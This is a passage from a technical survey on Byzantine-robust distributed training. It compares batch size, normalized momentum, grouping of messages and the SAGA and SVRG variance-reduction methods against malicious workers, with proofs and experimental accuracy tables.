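To test the prediction, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with a server and eight workers, each on its own graphics processor. They distributed the 50,000 training images at random and trained for 160 epochs with β = 0.9. The attackers used Baruch and colleagues' method, which hides a shift inside the noise. Batch sizes ranged from 32 per worker, which is common in this literature, to 1,024. The final test accuracies with Krum as the aggregator were as follows.

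| Batch size per worker | Updates | No attackers | 1 attacker | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31,250 | 91.08% | 55.84% | 38.55% |
| 64 | 15,625 | 89.98% | 63.22% | 54.15% |
| 128 | 7,812 | 89.71% | 75.06% | 55.98% |
| 256 | 3,906 | 89.15% | 84.47% | 59.28% |
| 512 | 1,953 | 86.15% | 85.68% | 83.42% |
| 1,024 | 977 | 84.97% | 83.48% | 83.45% |

At b = 32, three attackers lowered Krum's accuracy by more than 52 percentage points. Increasing b to 1,024 reduced that loss to 1.5 points. However, the column without attackers shows that the larger batches themselves lowered accuracy by 6 points. Large batches are known to cause this kind of loss in ordinary training, and it limits the accuracy this defence can reach.

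The other three aggregators started with higher accuracy but followed the same pattern. The table lists the batch size that gave the highest accuracy for each, with that accuracy in brackets.

| Aggregator | No attackers | 1 attacker | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 32 (91.08%) | 512 (85.68%) | 1,024 (83.45%) |
| Geometric median | 32 (92.02%) | 128 (89.68%) | 256 (87.62%) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 32 (92.30%) | 128 (89.16%) | 512 (83.25%) |
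| Centered clipping | 32 (92.52%) | 128 (88.94%) | 512 (87.46%) |

The best batch size rises with the number of attackers in every row, as predicted, but the size of the rise fits the formula less well. Between one attacker and three, the formula with c = 1 predicts a rise by a factor of 1.82. In the experiment, the best batch size doubled for Krum and the geometric median and quadrupled for the other two rules. This discrepancy is not serious, since the experiment tried only powers of two and some accuracies at neighbouring batch sizes are nearly equal. For Krum, the version of the formula with κ predicts that b* rises by less than 10% when one of the eight workers turns malicious, but the best batch size in the experiment jumped from 32 to 512, which is harder to explain.

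Momentum may account for part of the gap. In the theorem, β depends on the batch size b. Smaller batches get longer momentum averages, so each message reflects roughly the same number of examples for any b, and the main term of the bound does not depend on b. The experiment kept β at 0.9, so each message averaged roughly 320 examples at b = 32 and 10,000 at b = 1,024. A longer momentum average might have given the small batches some of the same protection.

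Yang and colleagues report the accuracies without error bars, and in each case they chose the initial step size, out of eight values, that gave the best final test accuracy. An operator under attack could not tune the step size this well. These problems don't cast serious doubt on a difference of 45 points, but they make differences of one or two points unreliable.

Larger batches helped much less against other attacks. When three workers sent −10 times their true values, the best batch size was 32, 64 or 128, depending on the aggregator. Those values lie far outside the spread of the honest workers' values, so reducing that spread makes little difference to how well an aggregator handles them. Against inner-product manipulation, centered clipping did best at b = 256, reaching 88.48% compared with 83.60% at b = 32, while the coordinate-wise median did best at b = 64.

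Under inner-product manipulation, Krum's accuracy stayed at 10% for every batch size, the same as random guessing among ten classes. With eight workers, three of them attackers, Krum compares each message with only its three nearest neighbours, and for an attacker's message, two of those are identical messages from the other attackers. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires 2δn + 2 to be less than n, and both equal 8.

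Large batches also save time. With centered clipping and no attackers, 160 epochs took 2,007 seconds at b = 32, 986 at b = 64, 522 at b = 128, 367 at b = 256 and 315 at b = 512. The workers compute the same number of gradients in each case, but with larger batches they exchange fewer messages with the server and make better use of their processors. Yang and colleagues timed b = 1,024 only in the 2023 version, where it took 309 seconds, almost no faster than b = 512. With three attackers, centered clipping reached 85% accuracy after 208 seconds at b = 512 and after 292 seconds at b = 256. It did not reach 85% at the other batch sizes.

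### Normalized momentum

To reduce the accuracy lost to large batches, Yang and colleagues borrowed a technique from ordinary large-batch training. Their method, ByzSGDnm (Byzantine-robust stochastic gradient descent with normalized momentum), divides the aggregate by its own length before the update. With u for the aggregate of the workers' momentum vectors,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\,\frac{u}{\|u\|} .$$

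Every step then has length γ, so attackers can still turn the update but cannot make it longer or shorter.

The convergence proof rests on comparing the error of u with the length of the gradient. If the error is at most a third of that length, the step goes downhill. If the error is larger, the step may go uphill, but only by a limited amount because its length is fixed. Both cases satisfy

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla f(x_t)\| + \frac{9\gamma}{2}\,\|u-\nabla f(x_t)\| + \frac{\gamma^2 L}{2}.$$

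Summing this over all rounds and substituting a bound on the error of u shows that the average gradient norm falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4). No stochastic gradient method can improve on that rate under the same assumptions, even without attackers.

This bound has its own best batch size,

$$\tilde b^* = \frac{9\left[\sqrt{2c\delta n(1-\delta)}+1\right]^{3/2}\sigma^2}{80\,n(1-\delta)\,LF_0},$$

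which also rises with δ but doesn't depend on the budget. With the constants used above it is about 6 for one attacker and 11 for three, whereas b* for ordinary momentum was 388 and 706. The two methods differ only in the length of their steps, and it is hard to believe that their best batch sizes really differ by a factor of more than 60. In the experiments both did well with batches in the hundreds. The bounds are useful for showing how the best batch size changes with δ, and close to useless for choosing one.

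The next table compares ordinary and normalized momentum when three attackers use the attack of Baruch and colleagues. In each cell, the result for ordinary momentum comes first.

| Batch size | Krum | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Centered clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 38.55 / 43.47% | 63.11 / 69.45% | 33.11 / 61.28% | 72.83 / 78.50% |
| 64 | 54.15 / 70.88% | 70.88 / 83.23% | 55.66 / 71.46% | 79.45 / 83.91% |
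| 128 | 55.98 / 80.20% | 82.08 / 86.63% | 66.38 / 80.24% | 84.94 / 86.56% |
| 256 | 59.28 / 82.83% | 87.62 / 88.66% | 82.47 / 83.55% | 87.25 / 88.32% |
| 512 | 83.42 / 85.12% | 86.95 / 89.13% | 83.25 / 86.03% | 87.46 / 88.53% |
| 1,024 | 83.45 / 85.93% | 84.75 / 88.16% | 80.94 / 85.74% | 83.70 / 87.89% |

Normalization helped in every setting tested, often by more than ten points at small and medium batch sizes. But it was not a substitute for larger batches, since normalized Krum at b = 32 was still 40 points behind ordinary Krum at b = 512.

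Against inner-product manipulation, by contrast, normalization mattered more than batch size. With the geometric median and a batch size of 32, normalization raised accuracy from 78.36% to 88.55%. Increasing the batch size to 512 without normalization raised it only to 84.09%. Krum stayed at 10% with or without normalization.

Normalization only partly offsets the loss from large batches. Without attackers, the coordinate-wise median lost 8.2 points with ordinary momentum and 4.2 points with normalized momentum when b rose from 32 to 1,024. The loss shrank from 7.0 to 4.0 points for centered clipping and from 5.5 to 4.1 for the geometric median, but it did not shrink for Krum. Normalization adds negligible computation, since 160 epochs took about the same time with both methods.

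### Averaging messages in groups

A server can also reduce the noise without asking for more gradients, by averaging some of the messages with each other before it aggregates them. Statisticians know a version of this as the median of means: they split a sample into groups, average each group and take the median of the averages. Chen, Su and Xu's early use of the geometric median followed this pattern. Karimireddy and colleagues call their version bucketing. In every round the server

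1. shuffles the n messages at random,
2. splits them into groups of at most s,
3. averages each group, and
4. gives the averages to the aggregator in place of the original messages.

Averaging s honest messages divides their squared distances by s, so ρ² becomes ρ²/s. However, one attacker is enough to spoil a whole group. There are only about n/s groups, and in the worst case every attacker lands in a different one, which raises the contaminated share from δ to sδ. For a (δ, c)-robust aggregator the error bound is then

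$$c \cdot (s\delta) \cdot \frac{\rho^2}{s} = c\,\delta\,\rho^2 ,$$

exactly what it was before. A larger batch on each worker does better because it lowers ρ² and leaves δ alone.

Grouping does help aggregators that fail the (δ, c) definition. In the earlier example, where honest workers send +1 or −1, the average of a pair is 0 half the time, +1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. With many workers, the median of these averages is therefore almost always 0, the correct answer.

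Karimireddy and colleagues make the groups as large as the aggregator can tolerate. If the aggregator withstands a contaminated share of up to δ_max, they set s to δ_max/δ, rounded down. The error is then of order ρ²/s, or δρ², which matches the lower bound from the previous section. They prove this error bound for Krum with δ_max below one quarter and for the geometric median with δ_max below one half. For the coordinate-wise median, their bound has an extra factor equal to the number of parameters, which they suspect comes from how they measure noise.

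Wu and colleagues' bound for the geometric median shows when the exchange is worthwhile. After grouping, and for workers with identical data, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{2-2s\delta}{1-2s\delta}\right)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{b}.$$

Grouping workers lowers the bound only when few of them are attackers. With one attacker among 50 workers, the bound is 4.2σ²/b without grouping. Groups of ten produce five averages, one of them contaminated, and lower the bound to 0.71σ²/b. With ten attackers among 50, pairs produce 25 averages, up to ten of them contaminated, and raise the bound from 7.1σ²/b to 18σ²/b. Over all group sizes, the bound is smallest when sδ is about 0.22, and pairs improve on no grouping only if δ is below about 15%.

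Averaging messages from randomly chosen workers also reduces the disagreement that comes from workers having different data, which a larger batch does not do. Karimireddy and colleagues divided an imbalanced version of MNIST by class among 20 honest workers, with no attackers. Averaging in groups of two raised accuracy from 82.60% to 97.34% for the geometric median, from 80.36% to 95.59% for the coordinate-wise median and from 89.90% to 93.27% for Krum. Centered clipping reached 98.78% with or without grouping, as expected of a rule that satisfies the (δ, c) definition by itself.

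Karimireddy and colleagues recommend s = 2, and report that centered clipping with groups of two withstood inner-product manipulation when nearly a quarter of the workers were attackers. *Fixing by Mixing* tested a similar share, 4 attackers among 17 workers, on MNIST with very different data on each worker. Grouping lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92.01% to 39.83% under an optimised form of Baruch and colleagues' attack. Groups of two would turn the 17 workers into nine averages, four of which may be contaminated, so the contaminated share can rise from 24% to 44%. Grouping did help the geometric median against three of the other four attacks, but a defender can't choose which attack to face.

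*Fixing by Mixing* remedies this by choosing the groups by distance instead of at random. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each message with the average of the (1 − δ)n messages closest to it, including the message itself. There are still n messages afterwards, and distant false ones don't enter the averages of honest workers. In the same experiment, the geometric median's lowest accuracy over five attacks was 57.86% alone, 39.83% with random groups and 75.27% with mixing. To find the closest messages, the server has to compare every pair, as it does for Krum.

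Mixing also changes which batch size is best. Yang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with different data on each worker, one attacker and the geometric median. Without mixing, larger batches raised accuracy with ordinary momentum from 10.16% at b = 32 to only 32.90% at b = 512. With mixing, accuracy fell from 80.56% at b = 32 to 58.78% at b = 512. They suggest that mixing lowers c, and therefore b*. Once the server had dealt with the differences between workers by mixing, larger batches mainly reduced the number of updates.

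## SAGA: storing a gradient for every training example

A worker can remove its sampling noise completely by computing the gradient on all of its m examples, but this requires m gradient computations per round. SAGA comes close to the same result with one new gradient per round. Aaron Defazio, Francis Bach and Simon Lacoste-Julien published it in 2014 for training without attackers. Each worker keeps the last gradient it computed for each of its examples and uses these old gradients to correct the new one. Because it stores a gradient for every example, the method only works for finite-sum problems.

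Wu and colleagues combined SAGA with the geometric median and called the result Byrd-SAGA, short for "Byzantine attack resilient distributed" SAGA. According to Malinovskii, they were the first to use variance reduction against Byzantine workers.

### One round of Byrd-SAGA

At the start, every honest worker computes the gradients of all its m examples, stores them in a table and sends their average to the server for the first update. In each later round, worker i receives the current parameters x and then

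1. draws one example j at random,
2. computes the gradient of that example's loss at x,
3. subtracts the gradient stored for example j,
4. adds the average of all m stored gradients,
5. sends the result to the server, and
6. overwrites the stored gradient for example j with the new one.

If φ with the indices i and j stands for the parameters at which worker i last computed the gradient of example j, the message is

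$$v_i = \nabla f_{i,j}(x) - \nabla f_{i,j}(\phi_{i,j}) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla f_{i,k}(\phi_{i,k}) .$$

Only one table entry changes per round, so in step 4 the worker can add 1/m of that change to a running average instead of summing the whole table. The server takes the geometric median of the n messages and subtracts γ times the result from x. Attackers have no access to an honest worker's table and can affect it only by moving x.

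Averaged over the m possible draws, the gradient the worker subtracts equals the table average it adds back. The expected message is therefore the full local gradient, as with a plain stochastic gradient, and the correction changes only how much the messages scatter around it.

### A table with three entries

Suppose a model has one parameter x and a worker holds three examples, whose gradients are x − 6, 2x and 3x − 6. The full local gradient is their average, 2x − 4, so the loss is lowest at x = 2. The worker fills its table with the gradients at x = 4, which average 4. With a step size of 0.25, the model moves to x = 3, where the full gradient is 2.

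| Example | Gradient | Stored value, from x = 4 | New value, at x = 3 | SAGA message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − 6 | −2 | −3 | −3 + 2 + 4 = 3 |
| 2 | 2x | 8 | 6 | 6 − 8 + 4 = 2 |
| 3 | 3x − 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 |

With plain stochastic gradients, a worker would send −3, 6 or 3, with a variance of 14 around the correct value, whereas with SAGA it sends 3, 2 or 1, with a variance of 0.67. If many honest workers hold these three examples, about a third of them would send −3 without SAGA, so an attacker could send −3 to push the model the wrong way without standing out. With SAGA, −3 is an outlier because every honest message is positive.

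Suppose the worker draws example 3. It sends 1, replaces the stored 6 with 3, and lowers the table average from 4 to 3. The model moves to x = 2.75, where the full gradient is 1.5. The worker's possible messages at this point are 1.75, 0.5 and 2.25, with a variance of 0.54. They still average 1.5, even though the table mixes gradients from two points.

Once the model has settled at x = 2 and the worker has refreshed every entry there, the table contains −4, 4 and 0, with an average of 0. Whichever example the worker draws, the new gradient equals the stored one, so the message is exactly 0. Plain stochastic gradients would still be −4, 4 or 0, with a variance of 10.7.

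### Why the noise vanishes

The noise in a SAGA message comes only from the change in gradients since the worker stored them. Smoothness limits that change to L times the distance the parameters have moved, which gives Wu and colleagues' bound

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_i - \nabla f_i(x)\|^2 \le \frac{L^2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|x-\phi_{i,j}\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side does not contain σ² or any other measure of how much the examples differ. In the example, L is 3 and x has moved by 1 since the worker filled the table, so the bound is 9, while the actual variance is 0.67. If x had moved by 0.1, both would be a hundred times smaller.

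The theorem assumes that f is smooth, but this step requires each example's loss to be smooth, which is how Gorbunov and colleagues state the assumption.

The bound also shows that the noise stays low only if x has moved little since the stored gradients were computed. A worker draws each example once every m rounds on average, so with 1,000 examples a typical table entry is about 1,000 rounds old. Workers with large datasets therefore need small steps, or batches that refresh several entries at a time.

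### Error floors with and without SAGA

Wu and colleagues proved one theorem for Byrd-SAGA and one for robust SGD, which here means the geometric median of plain stochastic gradients. Both assume that f is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth, that ζ² is finite and that δ is below one half. The theorem for robust SGD also requires a finite σ². With x* for the minimiser and C for the constant (2 − 2δ)/(1 − 2δ) from the geometric-median bound, robust SGD satisfies

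$$\mathbb{E}\|x_t-x^*\|^2 \le (1-\gamma\mu)^t\,\|x_0-x^*\|^2 + \frac{4}{\mu^2}\,C^2(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)$$

and Byrd-SAGA satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_t-x^*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{2}\right)^t\|x_0-x^*\|^2 + \frac{10}{\mu^2}\,C^2\zeta^2 .$$

There is a small extra term because servers only approximate the geometric median. In both bounds, the first term shrinks to zero as training continues, and the second is the error floor.

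Neither floor contains the step size γ, which is unusual. *A general framework for decentralized optimization with first-order methods* (2020) gives the remaining error of ordinary SGD as γσ²/μ. Without attackers, smaller steps can therefore make this error as small as desired, and SAGA mainly saves time. With attackers, reducing the gradient noise lowers the bound but taking smaller steps does not, because the attackers can push in the same direction every round.

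However, the first floor multiplies σ² + ζ² by 4, while the second multiplies ζ² by 10. Byrd-SAGA therefore has the smaller bound only if σ² is more than 1.5 times ζ². Wu and colleagues compare the two floors in order notation, which omits these constants. With σ² = 100, δ = 0.2 and μ = 1, the floors are as follows.

| ζ² | Robust SGD | Byrd-SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,844 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2,847 | 7 |
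| 25 | 3,556 | 1,778 |
| 100 | 5,689 | 7,111 |

The second row is typical of shuffled data. If each worker receives 1,000 examples at random, its full local gradient differs from the overall one only by chance, so ζ² is about σ²/1,000. The last row is closer to the case where each worker holds a different kind of data.

In the last row, the 10 is larger than the 4 because the proof sets aside half of each round's guaranteed progress to offset table entries going out of date, and allows a further 25% for the noise this causes. This does not show that SAGA does harm there. The effect is real, since attackers who keep x moving also keep the tables out of date, but nothing in the proof indicates that it is as large as the difference between the two numbers.

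### The step size and the number of examples

The Byrd-SAGA theorem holds only for very small steps:

$$\gamma \le \frac{\mu}{4\sqrt5\,C\,L^2\,m^2} .$$

For 50 honest workers and 20 attackers, C is 3.33. If each worker holds 1,000 examples and L/μ is 10, the first term of the theorem's bound takes about 6 billion rounds to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). Defazio and colleagues' analysis of ordinary SAGA allows a step size of 1/(3L) for any m and gives the same reduction in about 4,000 rounds.

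Gorbunov and colleagues point out that Byrd-SAGA has a far worse guarantee than ordinary SAGA, even when no worker is Byzantine and all hold the same data. They blame the geometric median, whose output does not equal the true gradient on average, even if all its inputs do. This bias is a problem because analyses of SAGA rely on errors cancelling over time. Changing the aggregator would not help, because all known robust rules have the same bias.

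Bias explains part of the gap, but the square on m has a more mundane cause. The proof tracks S, the average squared distance between the current parameters and the points at which the workers computed their stored gradients. In expectation,

$$S_{t+1} \le \left(1+\frac1a\right)\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2 + (1+a)\left(1-\frac1m\right)S_t$$

for any a > 0. Wu and colleagues set a = 1/m, which makes the factor in front of the old value of S equal to 1 − 1/m². In this calculation the tables take about m² rounds to catch up with the model, although a worker refreshes most of its table in a few times m rounds. With a = 1/(2m) the factor is below 1 − 1/(2m), and the rest of the argument goes through with the same floor and the limit

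$$\gamma \le \frac{\mu}{4\sqrt{15}\,C\,L^2\,m} .$$

The number of rounds falls from 6 billion to about 10 million. This is still thousands of times more than ordinary SAGA needs, and the remaining gap may well be due to the bias.

In practice, Wu and colleagues ignored the limit. One of their experiments used a step size of 0.02 with about 1,000 examples per worker. The regularisation in that experiment makes L at least 0.01, so the theorem's limit on the step size is at most 0.0000034. Training still converged with a step nearly 6,000 times as large.

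### Fifty honest workers and twenty attackers

Wu and colleagues tested Byrd-SAGA on regularised logistic regression, which is strongly convex. They divided the data among 50 honest workers and added 20 attackers. The datasets were IJCNN1, which has 49,990 training examples with 22 features each, and COVTYPE, which has 581,012 examples with 54 features each. They ran plain SGD, SGD with batches of 50, and SAGA, each with averaging and with the geometric median. They tuned the step sizes without attackers, as an operator could do in practice.

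The experiments used three attacks. In the Gaussian attack, the false messages are the honest average plus random noise, and in the sign-flipping attack they are −3 times the honest average. In the zero-gradient attack, each of the 20 attackers sends an equal share of the negative sum of the honest messages, so all the messages sum to zero and plain averaging stops updating the model.

Every method that used averaging failed under attack. With the geometric median on IJCNN1, SAGA came closest to the minimum, followed by SGD with batches of 50 and then plain SGD. The variance of the honest messages was also lowest for SAGA, at about 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻² for SGD with batches of 50 and 10⁻¹ for plain SGD. SAGA computed one fiftieth as many gradients per round as SGD with batches of 50.

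On COVTYPE, SAGA's advantage was smaller. SAGA and SGD with batches of 50 had noise of the same order and reached a similar final loss, although SAGA reached it sooner because it could use a larger step size. The advantage was probably smaller because each worker held about 11,600 examples instead of 1,000, so the stored gradients were much older.

In the clearest test of the theory, every honest worker had the whole IJCNN1 dataset. Heterogeneity was therefore zero, so Byrd-SAGA's error floor should disappear while robust SGD's remains. As predicted, Byrd-SAGA's error kept falling towards zero, and both versions of SGD stopped at the same levels as before. All three methods took steps 50 times smaller than in the first experiment, so the result also supports the claim that smaller steps don't remove the error that attackers cause.

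Wu and colleagues also tried other aggregators with SAGA. The geometric median did best under the Gaussian attack, and Krum did best under the other two. However, Krum requires the number of attackers as an input, and they proved no theorem for it.

To test a problem the theory doesn't cover, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on MNIST for 15,000 rounds. The final accuracies with the geometric median were as follows.

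| Attack | Plain SGD | SGD, batches of 50 | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Gaussian | 92.5% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Sign flipping | 0.03% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
| Zero gradient | 26.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

Larger batches beat SAGA by about four points under sign flipping and lost by eleven under the zero-gradient attack. This reversal is odd because the two attacks are almost the same. With 50 honest workers and 20 attackers, each attacker sends −2.5 times the honest average in the zero-gradient attack and −3 times in sign flipping. Such a small change should hardly affect which method does better, and the table has no error bars, so it doesn't establish which is more robust. It does show that both are much better than plain SGD. SAGA also required far fewer gradients, about 16,200 per worker including the first pass over the data, compared with 750,000 for batches of 50.

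None of these attacks hides in the gradient noise, as Baruch and colleagues' attack does, although attacks like theirs are the main reason for reducing that noise.

### When workers hold different data

SAGA does not reduce heterogeneity. *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines it with a method that does, an early form of Karimireddy and colleagues' grouping. The server picks s messages at random, averages them, and repeats this n times without using any message more than s times. It then takes the geometric median of the n averages.

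At most sδn of the averages contain a false message, so δ must stay below 1/(2s). C_s denotes C with δ replaced by sδ. The floors compare as follows, without the factor 1/μ² and numerical constants.

| Workers send | Server applies | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradients | Geometric median | C²(σ² + ζ²) |
| Stochastic gradients | Grouping, then geometric median | about C_s²(σ² + ζ²)/s |
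| SAGA messages | Geometric median | C²ζ² |
| SAGA messages | Grouping, then geometric median | about C_s²ζ²/s |

As with plain gradients, grouping helps only when few workers are attackers. With 30 workers and s = 2, it lowers Byrd-SAGA's floor from 5.1ζ² to 3.5ζ² if three workers are attackers, but raises it from 7.1ζ² to 17.7ζ² if six are.

In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues divided MNIST by class among 30 workers, with three workers to each digit, and made the six workers that held two of the digits Byzantine. These attackers all copied the messages of one honest worker. No honest worker had examples of the two missing digits, so the best possible accuracy was 80%. SAGA with grouping reached about 73% with a simple linear classifier, noticeably better than Byrd-SAGA, Krum and the geometric median of plain gradients. Groups of three and four also worked, although the theorem does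 not cover them at this share of attackers.

The attack explains why SAGA could not succeed alone. A copied message is an honest gradient, so reducing noise does not make it look more suspicious. Copying raises one digit's share of the 30 messages from three to nine.

With only three attackers, Byrd-SAGA did well on a small neural network, while the geometric median of plain gradients failed. When Peng and colleagues instead shuffled MNIST, split it evenly among the workers, and used batches of 32, every robust method they tried withstood Gaussian noise and sign flipping, and SAGA made little difference.

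### Training without a server

Some networks have no server. Each worker keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with its neighbours. Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, brought SAGA to this setting with a method called BRAVO-SAGA. Worker i updates its own parameters by

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \gamma\Big(v_i + \lambda \sum_{k} \mathrm{sign}(x_i - z_k)\Big),$$

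where v with index i is its SAGA estimate, the sum runs over its neighbours, and z with index k is the model that neighbour k sent. The sign function replaces each parameter's difference with +1 or −1 (or 0 if there is none). A neighbour can therefore pull each parameter by at most γλ per round, however extreme the model it sends.

For strongly convex losses, BRAVO-SAGA converges linearly to an error floor that does not depend on σ². The step-size limit shrinks as 1/m rather than 1/m². For small steps, the floor is proportional to λ², to the number of parameters, and to the sum over honest workers of the squared number of Byzantine neighbours. Peng and colleagues also proved that no method of this type can achieve an error of lower order.

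Heterogeneity still matters because it determines how large λ must be. If λ is too small, honest workers with different data converge to different models, but increasing λ gives attackers more influence.

Here, unlike in Byrd-SAGA, noise reduction mostly speeds up convergence, because the sign function already limits each attacker's influence at any noise level. DRSA, an earlier method with the same update but plain stochastic gradients, has an extra error term proportional to γσ². Shrinking the step size over time removes this term, and DRSA then reaches an error floor of the same order as with SAGA, but slowly.

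Peng and colleagues tested this with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, in a random network that connected each pair with probability one half. BRAVO-SAGA converged faster than DRSA with shrinking steps and came closer to the solution than DRSA with constant steps. The gain in accuracy was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, than on MNIST, and the plain gradients were also much noisier on Fashion-MNIST. However, the researchers set λ to 0.0001 for sign flipping, 0.005 for Gaussian attacks and 0.02 for copied models on data divided by class, and an operator could not choose λ this way without knowing which attack to expect.

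### Later comparisons

Recent work has kept Byrd-SAGA's idea of reducing variance more often than its table of gradients. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues for the view that variance reduction on each honest worker is essential, but its algorithm uses larger batches and Nesterov's acceleration, a form of momentum, instead of a table. *BROADCAST* (2021) keeps the table and adds message compression.

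*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) compared Byrd-SAGA with three newer variance-reduced methods, including one it proposed. The task was regularised logistic regression with batches of 325 and 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, with different data on each worker. The method it proposed converged fastest under sign flipping and under label flipping, in which attackers train on false labels. A method that occasionally computes full gradients did particularly well against Baruch and colleagues' attack, as did Gorbunov and colleagues' method against inner-product manipulation. Byrd-SAGA did not stand out under any of the four attacks.

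Malinovskii also ranks Gorbunov and colleagues' method first for theoretical guarantees. Its guarantees cover non-convex losses, whereas Byrd-SAGA's theorem requires strong convexity. Gorbunov and colleagues left Byrd-SAGA out of their experiments because its memory use grows with the number of local examples and because its table stores one gradient per example, while standard software computes one per batch.

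## SVRG: correcting with a periodic full gradient

A worker that cannot afford SAGA's table can correct its gradients with a single earlier version of the model. This is the idea of SVRG (stochastic variance-reduced gradient), which Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang published in 2013 for training without attackers. Each worker keeps a reference point w, which is a copy of the parameters from some earlier round, and the full local gradient at w. It then draws b examples, computes the gradient of each at both x and w, and sends

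$$v_i = \frac1b\sum_{j \in S_i}\big(\nabla f_{i,j}(x) - \nabla f_{i,j}(w_i)\big) + \nabla f_i(w_i),$$

where S with index i is the set of drawn examples. Like SAGA's, the estimate is unbiased, because the terms at w cancel on average.

Take again the worker whose three examples have the gradients x − 6, 2x and 3x − 6, and let w = 4, where the full gradient is 4. At x = 3 the possible messages are 3, 2 and 1, the same as with SAGA, because the whole SAGA table also came from x = 4. At x = 2.75 they are 2.75, 1.5 and 0.25, with a variance of 1.04. SAGA's variance there was 0.54, since it had already refreshed one table entry. SVRG's noise keeps growing as x moves away from w, and falls again when the worker chooses a new reference point. If each example's loss is L-smooth,

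$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_i-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2 \le \frac{L^2}{b}\,\|x-w_i\|^2 .$$

Johnson and Zhang's version refreshes w after a fixed number of rounds. In loopless SVRG (L-SVRG), the worker instead refreshes w in each round with a small probability p, which makes the method easier to analyse. *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Federated Optimization* (2020) credits L-SVRG to Hofmann and colleagues and says Kovalev and colleagues later rediscovered it.

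L-SVRG uses less memory than SAGA but more computation. Each round takes 2b gradients for the drawn examples and, on average, pm for the refresh, for a total of 3b with the usual choice p = b/m, compared with b for SAGA. Peng and colleagues state that L-SVRG takes twice as much computation as SAGA, but this leaves out either the second gradient per example or the refresh.

### One round of BR-LSVRG

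Fedin and Gorbunov (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, combined this estimator with a (δ, c)-robust aggregator that does not need to know ρ², such as a median applied after grouping. They call the method BR-LSVRG and assume that every worker can draw from the same m examples, so ζ² = 0. At the start each honest worker sets w to the initial parameters and computes the full gradient there. In every round,

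1. the server sends x to all workers,
2. each honest worker draws b examples, independently of the others,
3. it computes their gradients at x and at its own w, and sends the corrected average v,
4. it tosses its coin and, with probability p, replaces w by x and computes the full gradient at the new w for use in the next round, and
5. the server aggregates the n messages and subtracts γ times the result from x.

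The workers toss their coins separately, so their reference points usually differ. In synchronous training, the other workers have to wait whenever one starts a full pass over the data. With 13 honest workers and p = 0.01, this happens in about 12% of rounds.

### An unbiased estimate behind a biased aggregator

Fedin and Gorbunov wanted to know how unbiased estimators behave with a provably robust aggregator, since Byrd-SAGA had used the geometric median alone. The difficulty shows up in a single line of their proof. Let ḡ be the average of the honest messages. For a μ-strongly convex loss with minimiser x*,

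$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\|x_{t+1}-x^*\|^2 \le{}& \Big(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{2}\Big)\|x_t-x^*\|^2 - 2\gamma\,\big(f(x_t)-f(x^*)\big) \\ &+ 2\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\bar g\|^2 + 2\gamma\Big(\frac1\mu+\gamma\Big)\mathbb{E}\|\mathrm{AGG}-\bar g\|^2 .\end{aligned}$$

The honest average ḡ equals the true gradient on average, so its errors in the direction of x* cancel, and sampling noise enters only through the third term, multiplied by γ². The aggregation error doesn't cancel, since attackers can point it away from x* in every round. Bounding this error uses up half of the progress that strong convexity guarantees and leaves the last term, which has a factor of about γ/μ.

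For small steps, γ/μ is far larger than γ². With γ = 1/(12L) and a condition number L/μ of 100, a unit of squared aggregation error counts about 1,200 times as much as a unit of ‖ḡ‖². The usual L-SVRG proof relies on small steps to make the γ² term small relative to the guaranteed progress, which is proportional to γ. Smaller steps don't do this for the aggregation error term, because it is also proportional to γ.

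Gorbunov and colleagues had avoided the problem by choosing a recursive estimator, whose analysis tolerates bias. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* also builds on a recursive estimator. The next section explains how these estimators work. Fedin and Gorbunov instead kept the unbiased estimator and used the batch size to control the aggregation error.

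### Two guarantees

Both of their theorems assume that each example's loss is convex and L-smooth and that f is μ-strongly convex. The first also assumes a finite σ². For any batch size and any γ up to the smaller of 1/(12L) and p/μ, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_t-x^*\|^2 \le \Big(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{2}\Big)^t\,\Psi_0 + \frac{32\,c\delta\sigma^2}{b\,\mu^2}\,(1+\gamma\mu),$$

where Ψ₀ is the initial squared distance plus a term for the initial reference points. The error floor is of order cδσ²/(bμ²). Since γμ is at most 1/12, smaller steps barely change it, and for a given problem and aggregator the operator can lower it only with a larger batch. With σ² = 100, cδ = 0.2 and μ = 1 it is about 640/b.

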